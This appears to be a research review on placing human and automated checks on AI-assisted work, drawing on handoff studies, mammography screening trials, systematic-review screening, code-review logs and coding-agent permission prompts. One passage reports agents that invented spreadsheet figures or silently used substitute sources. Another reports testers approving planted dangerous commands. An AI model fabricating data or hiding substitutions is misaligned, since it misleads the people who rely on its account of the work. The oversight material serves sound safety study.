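Thirteen students played a computer game set on a simplified hospital floor. Five patients in separate rooms each needed an item from a storeroom and then a message from a member of staff. The students had ten minutes, with a memory puzzle halfway through to make them forget things, and nobody could finish in time. They then had five minutes to write notes for a successor. The game logged where they went and what they picked up or delivered, but not what the characters told them.

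The software turns both the log and the notes into short statements of fact. It matches the two sets, marks each fact's source and any conflicts, and deletes anything out of date. For example, if Lily is waiting for medicine in the notes but the log shows she later received it, the software deletes that need. A language model then writes a report that lists the unmet needs and where to find the people and items involved.

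Bishop and colleagues scored each record by how much searching it would save a successor. They gave credit for recording where each patient was, what the patient needed and where to get it. Facts that were harder to rediscover earned more credit, and vague ones earned partial credit. For example, a hint that narrows five possible rooms to two earns 1 − 2/5, or 60 per cent, of the credit. For each false statement, they deducted the amount of searching needed to find the true fact.

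| What the record drew on | Search effort saved | Cost of false statements | Total cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's notes alone | 159 | 136 | 1,151 |
| The log alone | Less than with both sources reconciled | 0 | 275 |
| Notes and log, reconciled first | 549 | 46 | 370 |
| Notes and log, in a single prompt | No detectable difference from reconciling first | 180 | 773 |

These are medians in the study's own units. The total adds the remaining searching to three times the penalty for false statements, a weight the researchers chose. With that weight, the log alone did better than the two sources combined, because players had misremembered names and places and the software couldn't always correct them. A team that fears false information more than gaps might prefer a record drawn only from logs.

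A longer record that listed every known fact saved no more searching than the one that listed only what was still to do, and it saved much less per word.

The case for reconciling the sources first weakened when the researchers repeated the test with a newer model. The results in the table come from GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a single prompt containing the notes and the log had a total cost of 203, compared with 233 for the elaborate procedure. A team with a current model may therefore only need to give it both sources in one prompt. The elaborate procedure still leaves a record that someone can inspect, although the finished report doesn't show which statements came from the log.

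No successor ever took over a game, so the savings are calculated rather than observed. Hiding the conversations from the log also made the players' notes more useful than they might be in a workplace with fuller records. The scoring gave no credit for advice. About 35 per cent of the clauses in the players' notes passed on experience, such as the tip to deal with one patient at a time, and the procedure left most of this out. It seems sensible to attach the original notes to any record an AI writes from them.

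An AI's account of its own work may omit the most serious faults. One agent in the study by Wang and colleagues couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A summary of its steps largely repeated the instruction to extract the data. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given and used versions from the web without disclosing it. A record of the files this agent read would have revealed the substitution, but someone would have had to open the bills to discover the first agent's invented amounts.

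### Where to place the checks

Somebody therefore has to compare the work with its sources, and a team must decide when. Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues compared several points in AI-assisted health technology assessment in *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, an abstract for the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026. In these assessments, analysts collect and judge the evidence that health systems use to decide whether to pay for a treatment.

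The study used 100 intermediate outputs from ten cancer-drug scenarios, including definitions of the question, extracted data, choices of comparison treatment and citations. Experts judged 40 of the outputs wrong and 14 of those errors material, meaning serious enough to matter to the assessment. The study then estimated how many errors would remain if experts reviewed only the final output, reviewed once at the midpoint, or reviewed at each critical stage.

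Dhaundiyal and colleagues set rules in advance for which checkpoint could reasonably catch which type of error, then applied those rules, so no reviewer caught any of these errors. When staged review leaves no errors, this means only that the rules assigned every error to some checkpoint. The authors all work for Evalueserve, a research-services firm, and they conclude that experts should be in control throughout the process.

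The last two columns of the table show the results if reviewers get one chance at each error the rules assign to them and catch only 60 per cent of those errors.

| Where experts check | Errors left | Material errors left | Errors left at 60% | Material errors left at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 14 | 40 | 14 |
| Final output only | 24 | 1 | 30.4 | 6.2 |
| Midpoint only | 14 | 0 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
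| Each critical stage | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.6 |

With imperfect reviewers, staged review still leaves the fewest errors overall, but all three placements leave almost the same number of material errors. Under the rules, a final reviewer can catch 13 of the 14 material errors, so earlier checks can add little beyond a second chance to notice the same error. For material errors, the quality of each review may matter more than its placement.

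Staged review also takes more expert time. The study didn't measure how much, and it recommends a test with real timing. Early checks matter most when errors become harder to see later, so a team whose errors stay visible may do well enough with one careful review at the end.

A check can come even earlier, before anyone acts on a plan. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) built a system with this kind of check for simulated production lines that sort surgical instruments. An operator types a request, such as giving an urgent job priority, and a language model turns it into a structured plan. A simulation tests several ways to carry out the plan, and the operator accepts, revises or cancels the best one.

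The checks along the way, most of them automatic, stopped seven of eight invalid requests. But the language model mistranslated one priority rule, and the faulty plan reached the simulation even though one checkpoint covers this kind of mistake. A plan can work in simulation and still not be what the operator asked for, so reviewers need to see the original request alongside the plan. Only 18 of Ko and Lin's 28 workflow tests went as expected. They also didn't test whether people find more errors in a plan than in a finished result.

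### What changes the catch rate

Lijo planted errors in finished work and counted how many a reviewer found. The reviewer was an AI, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the percentages don't carry over to people. The experiment separates how much the reviewer checked from what it found when it checked, which is hard to observe in a person.

Each draft was a short brief with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups.

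Limiting lookups has much the same effect as limiting time. With no lookups the reviewer caught none of the wrong figures, with one it caught 32 per cent, with three 48 per cent, and with nine all of them. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer found the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have. Each further lookup added 8 or 9 percentage points. Each limit was tested on only 25 faulty drafts, so the exact relationship between lookups and errors caught is uncertain.

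The reviewer also caught some kinds of error more often than others. Across limits of one to nine lookups, it caught 89 per cent of errors in which a figure belonged to another company, so that the same number appeared twice in the draft. It caught between 44 and 67 per cent of the other kinds. A team that plants errors to test its own reviewers should therefore avoid ones that stand out on the page, such as a repeated number.

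#### Rare errors and false reputations

In another part of the experiment, the reviewer decided how much to check. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are wrong (27/600 minutes).

The reviewer knew the true error rate and followed this arithmetic closely. When 2 per cent of drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5 per cent it checked every figure in about half of the reviews, and from 10 per cent upwards it always checked every figure. It rarely checked just a few figures, although one well-chosen lookup would have been slightly better at the lower rates.

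Errors may also be easier to miss when they are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Lijo's experiment can't test for this, because the drafts at the 2 per cent rate contained no wrong figure and those at 5 per cent contained only one.

False information about the error rate did the most damage. The reviewer saw 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure. It caught all 12 when its instructions gave the true rate of 30 per cent, but only three when they gave a rate of 3 per cent. With the false rate, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the missed errors added an average of 135 minutes per draft under the stated time penalty.

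The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all its misses came from not looking up such a line. When automation bias takes this form, a team needs to make sure that reviewers open the sources.

In a third version, the reviewer again read that the error rate was 3 per cent, but with a warning to treat claims about past performance as unverified. It caught only five of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. Lijo cites a 2026 study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading information restored detection but warnings did not.

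This complicates the finding that people judging hotel reviews did much better once they knew how accurate the AI was. The accuracy figure they saw was correct and came from the same task. If a team has only a supplier's claim or a score from different work, it is probably safer not to show reviewers any figure.

#### Links to sources and explanations

Lijo also offers a model of how much a reviewer should check. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it and c the cost of missing it. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains is above

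κ/(c − R)

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. A reviewer who stops at this threshold lets through faulty drafts at the same rate however accurate the AI is, unless the AI's error rate is already below it. In this model, a more accurate AI mainly saves checking time, and a tenfold drop in its error rate saves about 11.5 minutes per draft.

Links to sources work differently because they reduce κ. If a link to the exact line in the accounts halves the time needed to find an error, the threshold falls to about 0.42 per cent, and half as many faulty drafts get through. The experiment didn't test this prediction, because it didn't vary how easy the sources were to reach. Nine lookups also always found the error in the experiment, whereas in the model some errors escape any search of limited length.

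To help reviewers, explanations would also have to make checking easier. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. Pointing to the decisive passage reduces that effort, but an explanation that merely sounds reasonable leaves the reviewer with just as much to look up. This may be one reason explanations helped so inconsistently in the experiments on AI advice.

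In the same model, with the same numbers, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes of review per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. A team that has to guess the AI's error rate should therefore guess high.

#### When there is nothing to find

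Planted errors can make a checkpoint look more useful than it is. Lijo wanted to compare planted errors with natural ones, but Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI that wrote the drafts, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. The reviewer looked up every figure in 20 of these and changed nothing. Drafting with Haiku and then reviewing took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method produced errors.

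A team can work out how many error-free drafts it needs to see before it drops a check. After n checked drafts without an error, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. It needs about 67 error-free drafts to put the rate below 4.5 per cent, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in this experiment, and about 300 to put it below 1 per cent. These estimates hold only if the drafts are the same kind of work from the same AI and the checker looks up every figure.

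## Trials in working services: breast screening and evidence reviews

Breast screening offers the largest tests of these patterns in everyday work. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so something like parallel analysis was routine before AI arrived. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting, a form of adjudication in which radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Those tests show whether the suspicion was right. Some missed cancers, called interval cancers, also come to light when doctors diagnose them before the woman's next screening.

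The two readings are independent in Germany, but not everywhere. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) explains that in southern Sweden the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes the same practice at all its sites. This kind of double reading is closer to checkpoint validation, with a radiologist in the AI's place.

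The multi-vendor study also illustrates why trials in running services are needed. It used old records of 275,900 mammograms to simulate replacing the second radiologist with an AI. If the AI flagged a mammogram that both radiologists had cleared, the simulation kept the radiologists' verdict. Nobody had recalled these women to check for cancer, so the study could not count any cancers that the AI found and both radiologists had missed.

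### One reader for most women, two for a few

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, analysed data from 105,915 women. About half had standard double reading. For the rest, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

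The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were instructed to look at the image before switching on the marks. A person read every mammogram and made every decision. In this report's terms, this was checkpoint validation with a second human reader for the images the AI rated most risky.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
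|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancer detection was 29 per cent higher with AI (interval 9 to 51 per cent), with 44.2 per cent fewer readings. The 83 additional recalls comprised 76 more cancers and seven more false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but at the 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, AI would save about 970 hours.

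The radiologists often overruled the AI. It gave 7.2 per cent of women the top score, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of all women in the AI group. They had instructions to recall everyone in the highest-scoring 1.2 per cent except obvious false alarms, but they recalled 38.9 per cent of that group.

MASAI's designers wanted the AI's risk score to influence the radiologists. They expected readers who knew the score to dismiss more harmless findings in low-scoring images and miss fewer cancers in high-scoring ones. Most of the earlier experiments treated the AI's influence on people as a danger, whereas MASAI made it part of the intervention. But the trial introduced the scores and marks and changed the number of readers all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

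The gap between the groups also seems to have grown during the trial. At the interim analysis of the first 80,020 women, radiologists had found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting those from the final totals leaves 94 with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more, though chance could explain part of the change.

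#### Cancers found between screenings

Detecting more cancers is a clear gain only if fewer appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This meets the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

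Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have been diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis). *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

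The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and the other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which carry the greatest risk of overdiagnosis, did not rise.

### A normal tag and a safety net

The German PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, was much larger but not randomised (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used it.

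The software tagged some images as normal before the radiologist looked at them, which is the AI-first order. The "safety net" alerts followed the human-first order. If the radiologist cleared an image that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look again.

The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4.

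The adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI software more often for easy images. The AI rated 59 per cent of the AI-supported images as normal, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this difference and for which radiologists read the images. They also ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention and found almost no effect, as expected. This result is reassuring, but less convincing than random assignment would be. Some of the authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

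The extra detection was also less clearly useful than in MASAI. The one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women consisted of about 0.6 in situ cancers and about 0.4 invasive ones. The number of invasive cancers detected rose by 7.8 per cent, with an interval from −4.3 to 21.3.

The safety net's records are more informative about how people use warnings. The safety net alerted a radiologist in 2,233 examinations, and the radiologist accepted the alert in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts issued. The second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. Still, alerts with that success rate seem a good use of a reviewer's time when they interrupt fewer than one reading in a hundred.

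PRAIM didn't reduce the number of readings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest, but they may always have read easy images faster. The study couldn't measure reading times without AI, so it doesn't show how much time the tags saved.

### Would a clean handoff of the easy images be safe?

Both studies still had a person read images that almost never contained cancer. The interim analysis of MASAI shows how the reading work was distributed. The last column assumes 50 readings an hour and excludes consensus meetings.

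| AI score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

If the AI had cleared the lowest group without a reader, the service would have saved about two-thirds of its remaining readings and missed at most six of the 244 cancers. The people who run and pay for the service should decide whether 100 hours of reading is too much for one cancer. The same hours spent on images scored 8 or 9 would find about 24 cancers, if enough of them were left to read.

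Eisemann and colleagues simulated a handoff of this kind. Radiologists in the AI-supported group had recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read the images tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower.

No service in the study ran that arrangement, and the simulation does not cover how the team would notice if the AI got worse. Random checks would hardly help, because a 5 per cent sample of MASAI's lowest group would contain about 1,500 images and, on average, only 0.3 detectable cancers. Interval cancers would reveal the problem, but perhaps two years later. A service that hands over its easy images would therefore need another warning system, such as a regular test on old images with known outcomes.

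### The AI as an independent reader

ScreenTrustCAD tested parallel independent analysis at a hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. Cases flagged by any of the three then went to a consensus discussion. Medical Xpress (2023) gives the number of cancers for each combination of readers.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used a similar design with 15,356 women at six German sites. They mainly studied adding the AI to two radiologists, but also calculated what would have happened if it had replaced one of them.

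| Who made the first judgments | Cancers found, Stockholm | Cancers found, Germany | Cases for consensus, Germany | Recalls, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | about 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| The AI alone | 246 | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

In Stockholm, one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, a ratio that AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* also reports. The AI as the only reader found 0.98 times as many. People still discussed the cases it flagged and decided whom to recall, so the results don't show that an AI can run the whole process.

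Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI found only eight more cancers in Stockholm and about five in Germany. Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more in Stockholm and ten in Germany, an increase of 8 to 10 per cent.

Finding those ten extra cancers in Germany meant 861 more consensus cases, or 86 for each extra cancer, and 149 more recalls, because any one reader could refer a case. The AI alone referred 1,223 cases, compared with 887 for the average radiologist, so it raised more false alarms as well as finding more cancers.

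Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI is a better trade-off. In the German study, it would have saved 15,356 readings, or about 307 hours at 50 readings an hour, but added 445 cases for consensus discussion. With three people in each discussion, the added cases would use up the time saved only if they took nearly 14 minutes each. The difference of about five cancers between this arrangement and two radiologists could be due to chance.

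Teams can also limit the number of disputes. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, the AI checked images that two radiologists had already read, and one radiologist reviewed the extra cases it flagged. In the pilots, the AI flagged about 11 per cent of images. Before live use, the team raised the threshold for flagging to suit the staff available, which reduced the share to 7.4 per cent. Over all three phases, this process found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls.

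#### Different readers miss different cancers

Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found with the help of AI* (2023) credits the result in Stockholm to slight differences in how people and AI perceive images. The German data support this. The AI recognised 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while the average radiologist recognised seven. But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a relatively slow-growing type. The AI also missed 13 cancers, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. These numbers are small, but they show why a team comparing an AI with a person shouldn't treat all errors as equal.

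The different strengths of the AI and the radiologists don't make their errors independent. In Stockholm, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227 cancers. The radiologists found another 23 that the AI missed, and the AI found 19 that both radiologists missed. If the misses were independent, all three readers would have missed only about two cancers (23 × 19/227).

The true number was probably much higher. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a population the size of Stockholm's would have about 98 interval cancers. Many of these would have been invisible at screening, but Lång and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 30 per cent show highly suspicious signs in the earlier image, or roughly 20 to 29 cancers here. The AI would have flagged only some of them. A team therefore can't safely estimate its remaining errors from how often its two sides disagree.

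A better AI won't necessarily reduce these shared misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of one system. The newer version improved mainly on the cancers that people already found. It gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but to 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 per cent before.

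Independence also depends on whether readers see each other's results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a small reader study, the final decision was right 80.8 per cent of the time when an AI read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. The AI raised many false alarms, and the second readers apparently didn't correct enough of them.

### How far the screening results apply to documents

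The overall benefit is less certain than it appears from the best-known results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies. Three randomised or paired studies gave a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), and five non-randomised studies gave 1.22 (interval 1.08 to 1.37). Ciurescu and colleagues warn that differences between the women or readers being compared could produce this pattern. The studies also combined people and AI in different ways, so neither average describes a particular arrangement.

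The evidence has been strong enough to affect policy. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to assign each mammogram to one or two human readers. MASAI used the same arrangement, in which a person still reads every mammogram.

A team that analyses documents should be careful about copying MASAI's procedure. The procedure reduced human readings from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15, but most analytic teams already have only one person read each document. For them, it would add a second reading of the riskiest items and save no labour. They could save labour only by having no person read some documents, which MASAI didn't test.

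Triage also works unusually well when positives are rare. In MASAI's interim data, the AI could put about three-quarters of the women in a group where only one in 5,000 had a cancer that the radiologists found. In the safety-training example, about 60 per cent of the reports support the claim, so the team couldn't assume that a large share were almost certainly negative, though the AI might still pick out easy reports.

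A radiologist in screening also answers the same question thousands of times a year, whether to recall a woman, using images from similar machines and an AI trained for that decision, while an analyst may have a new question every month. Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI accuracy varied so much between studies that they recommend local testing even for another breast-screening programme. A team with a new kind of document has more reason to test locally.

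### Machine screening in an evidence review

A systematic review, which collects the studies on a question following a written procedure, is the closest analytic equivalent to breast screening. Reviewers sort many titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant, then read the promising papers in full and extract their data. Ciurescu and colleagues documented this process in unusual detail for their own review. Their screening software used fixed rules rather than AI, but their account still shows what can happen when a team has a machine do the first sort.

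The review team had 1,743 records after removing duplicates. Software screened the titles and abstracts and passed 151 records to two reviewers, who independently assessed the full texts. A third reviewer settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve by discussion. The screening was therefore a clean handoff, and the full-text assessment was parallel independent analysis between people. At least two people agreed on each of the 26 studies included, but no one routinely checked the 1,592 records that the software had rejected.

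While revising the paper, the team tested this stage with a second set of rules, written separately and based mainly on subject headings instead of the wording of abstracts. The second set passed 385 records and gave a different result from the first set on 250. An initial assessment ruled out 230 of those, and two reviewers read the other 20 in full.

This uncovered three eligible studies that the first rules had rejected. The rules had also rejected three others, which the team had already recovered from reference lists, so the clean handoff had missed six of the 26 studies (23 per cent). Finding them by comparison meant resolving 250 disputes, about 42 for each missed study. The German radiologists discussed roughly twice as many mammograms for each extra cancer, although judging an abstract and discussing a mammogram take different amounts of time.

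The comparison gave nobody a reason to read the 1,350 records that both sets of rules rejected. Both could have rejected a relevant study because it had a vague abstract and poor subject headings. A language model might identify such a study from its meaning, or the vague abstract might lead it to reject the study too. Reviews have no equivalent of interval cancers, since no later diagnosis reveals that a study is missing. The team has to look for missed studies by checking reference lists or reading a sample of the rejected records.

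A review team could test an AI screener much as the Stockholm hospital tested its AI. Two people and the AI would judge every abstract without seeing one another's answers, and the team would read in full any paper that any of them selected. It could then count the eligible studies each combination of screeners found and the extra papers the team had to read. Until it has those counts, replacing one human screener is safer than replacing both, because a person still reads every abstract.

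#### Extracting the data

Two reviewers also extracted the data independently and settled differences by going back to the source. This would still be parallel independent analysis if an AI replaced one of them, but it would be checkpoint validation if the AI extracted the data and one person checked it.

Some extraction errors come from choosing the wrong result, even if it is copied correctly. One study in the review had tested several AI systems, and Ciurescu and colleagues originally used the result of the best one. This made AI look more accurate than it should have, so after peer review they used the middle result instead. The figure fell from 0.956 to 0.922 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two careful extractors following the original approach, or an AI given the same instructions, would have copied the same number, so comparing their forms would have shown perfect agreement despite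 the error.

An error in the search can do even more damage. The team's first search used an index term for CT scans instead of one for a three-dimensional form of mammography. It returned 4,043 records, many of them irrelevant, and missed relevant reports. A peer reviewer noticed the mistake, and the team had to repeat all the screening and extraction. Neither a second screener nor an AI can select a study that the search never found, so it makes sense to put a checkpoint on the search strategy before screening starts.

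Many reviews have only one screener. Sánchez worked alone to select the studies for *Augmentation or erosion* and acknowledges that selection errors are possible. An AI screener would not have replaced anyone, and every disagreement would have added work. It might still have been worth using to find overlooked studies, but the 44 per cent workload saving in MASAI is no guide to how much work it would have added.

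## What records of working pipelines show

Over months or years, workplace records show how often busy people skip checks or hurry through them. Trials show less of this because researchers decide who checks what, and participants mostly follow the plan. But several things usually change during the period the records cover, so it is hard to tell what caused a result.

### Code review at twice the volume

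Software teams keep the most detailed records. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared code. This is a form of checkpoint validation, and the system logs who reviewed each change, when, and whether they wrote a comment.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied logs of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with usage records from its AI coding tools, but took no part in the analysis.

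Pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Approximate share of pull requests | Before the rise | At the end |
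|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | 50% | 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Before the number of pull requests rose, about 11 of every 100 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before. Reviewers also commented on more pull requests, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the original 100. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while roughly doubling the number of approvals without comment.

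An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't show exactly how thorough the reviews were. The timings don't show this either, because they include time spent waiting. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

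Thorough review became slower too. Before the rise, one in ten pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first work on the code to the merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The queue model predicts such delays when reviewers are near capacity. Across all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed this kind of review, so the fall doesn't show that the queue had cleared.

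#### Did quality suffer?

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent, though He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat.

The lost human reviews may have been unnecessary, either because the automated reviewers found what people used to find or because people never found much. Reverts alone can't establish this, because someone reverts a change only after noticing a fault and thinking it serious enough to undo the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

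He and colleagues used follow-up bug fixes as one sign of extra faults. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, which seems right, but faults that take a year to surface would not appear in these records.

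The changes in review also have no comparison group. During the same period, the company added AI reviewers, began approving some changes automatically and gained access to better models. It also had many new code repositories and no limit on AI spending, which He and colleagues consider unusually favourable conditions. AI use accounted for only part of the doubling in output, a rise of about 1.46 times when the researchers compared developers with their co-workers in the same month.

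The workload and the company's decision to route work around reviewers seem to explain the loss of human review better than too little or too much trust in AI-written code. After adjustment for author, month and size, AI-labelled pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review.

#### Other organisations

Public records suggest a similar pattern, but the evidence is less certain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted formal human reviews in the AI repositories of 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) without signs of AI use, a rate that stayed roughly level from early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

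Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 among those the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many AI agents at once. By the end, only 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI use, and undetected AI work among the rest could hide part of any real difference.

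Surveys add little on how much people check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether AI comments on pull requests were valid, but this doesn't show how long they spent or how many errors they found. Self-reported checking times need the same caution as the programmers' estimates of their own speed in METR's trial, and more if they come from a company that sells the tool. The interviews are more useful because they suggest that growing volume pushes developers to review with AI, as it apparently did at He and colleagues' company.

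### When an approval no longer means a check

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approval to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

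The 97 per cent doesn't prove this by itself, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who stopped only those would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who approved everything unread would approve 100 per cent. The log also leaves out many decisions, because users can turn off the approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

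Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
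| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110, so correlated errors were a minor problem. The larger problem was that the testers caught too few commands. If they had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six.

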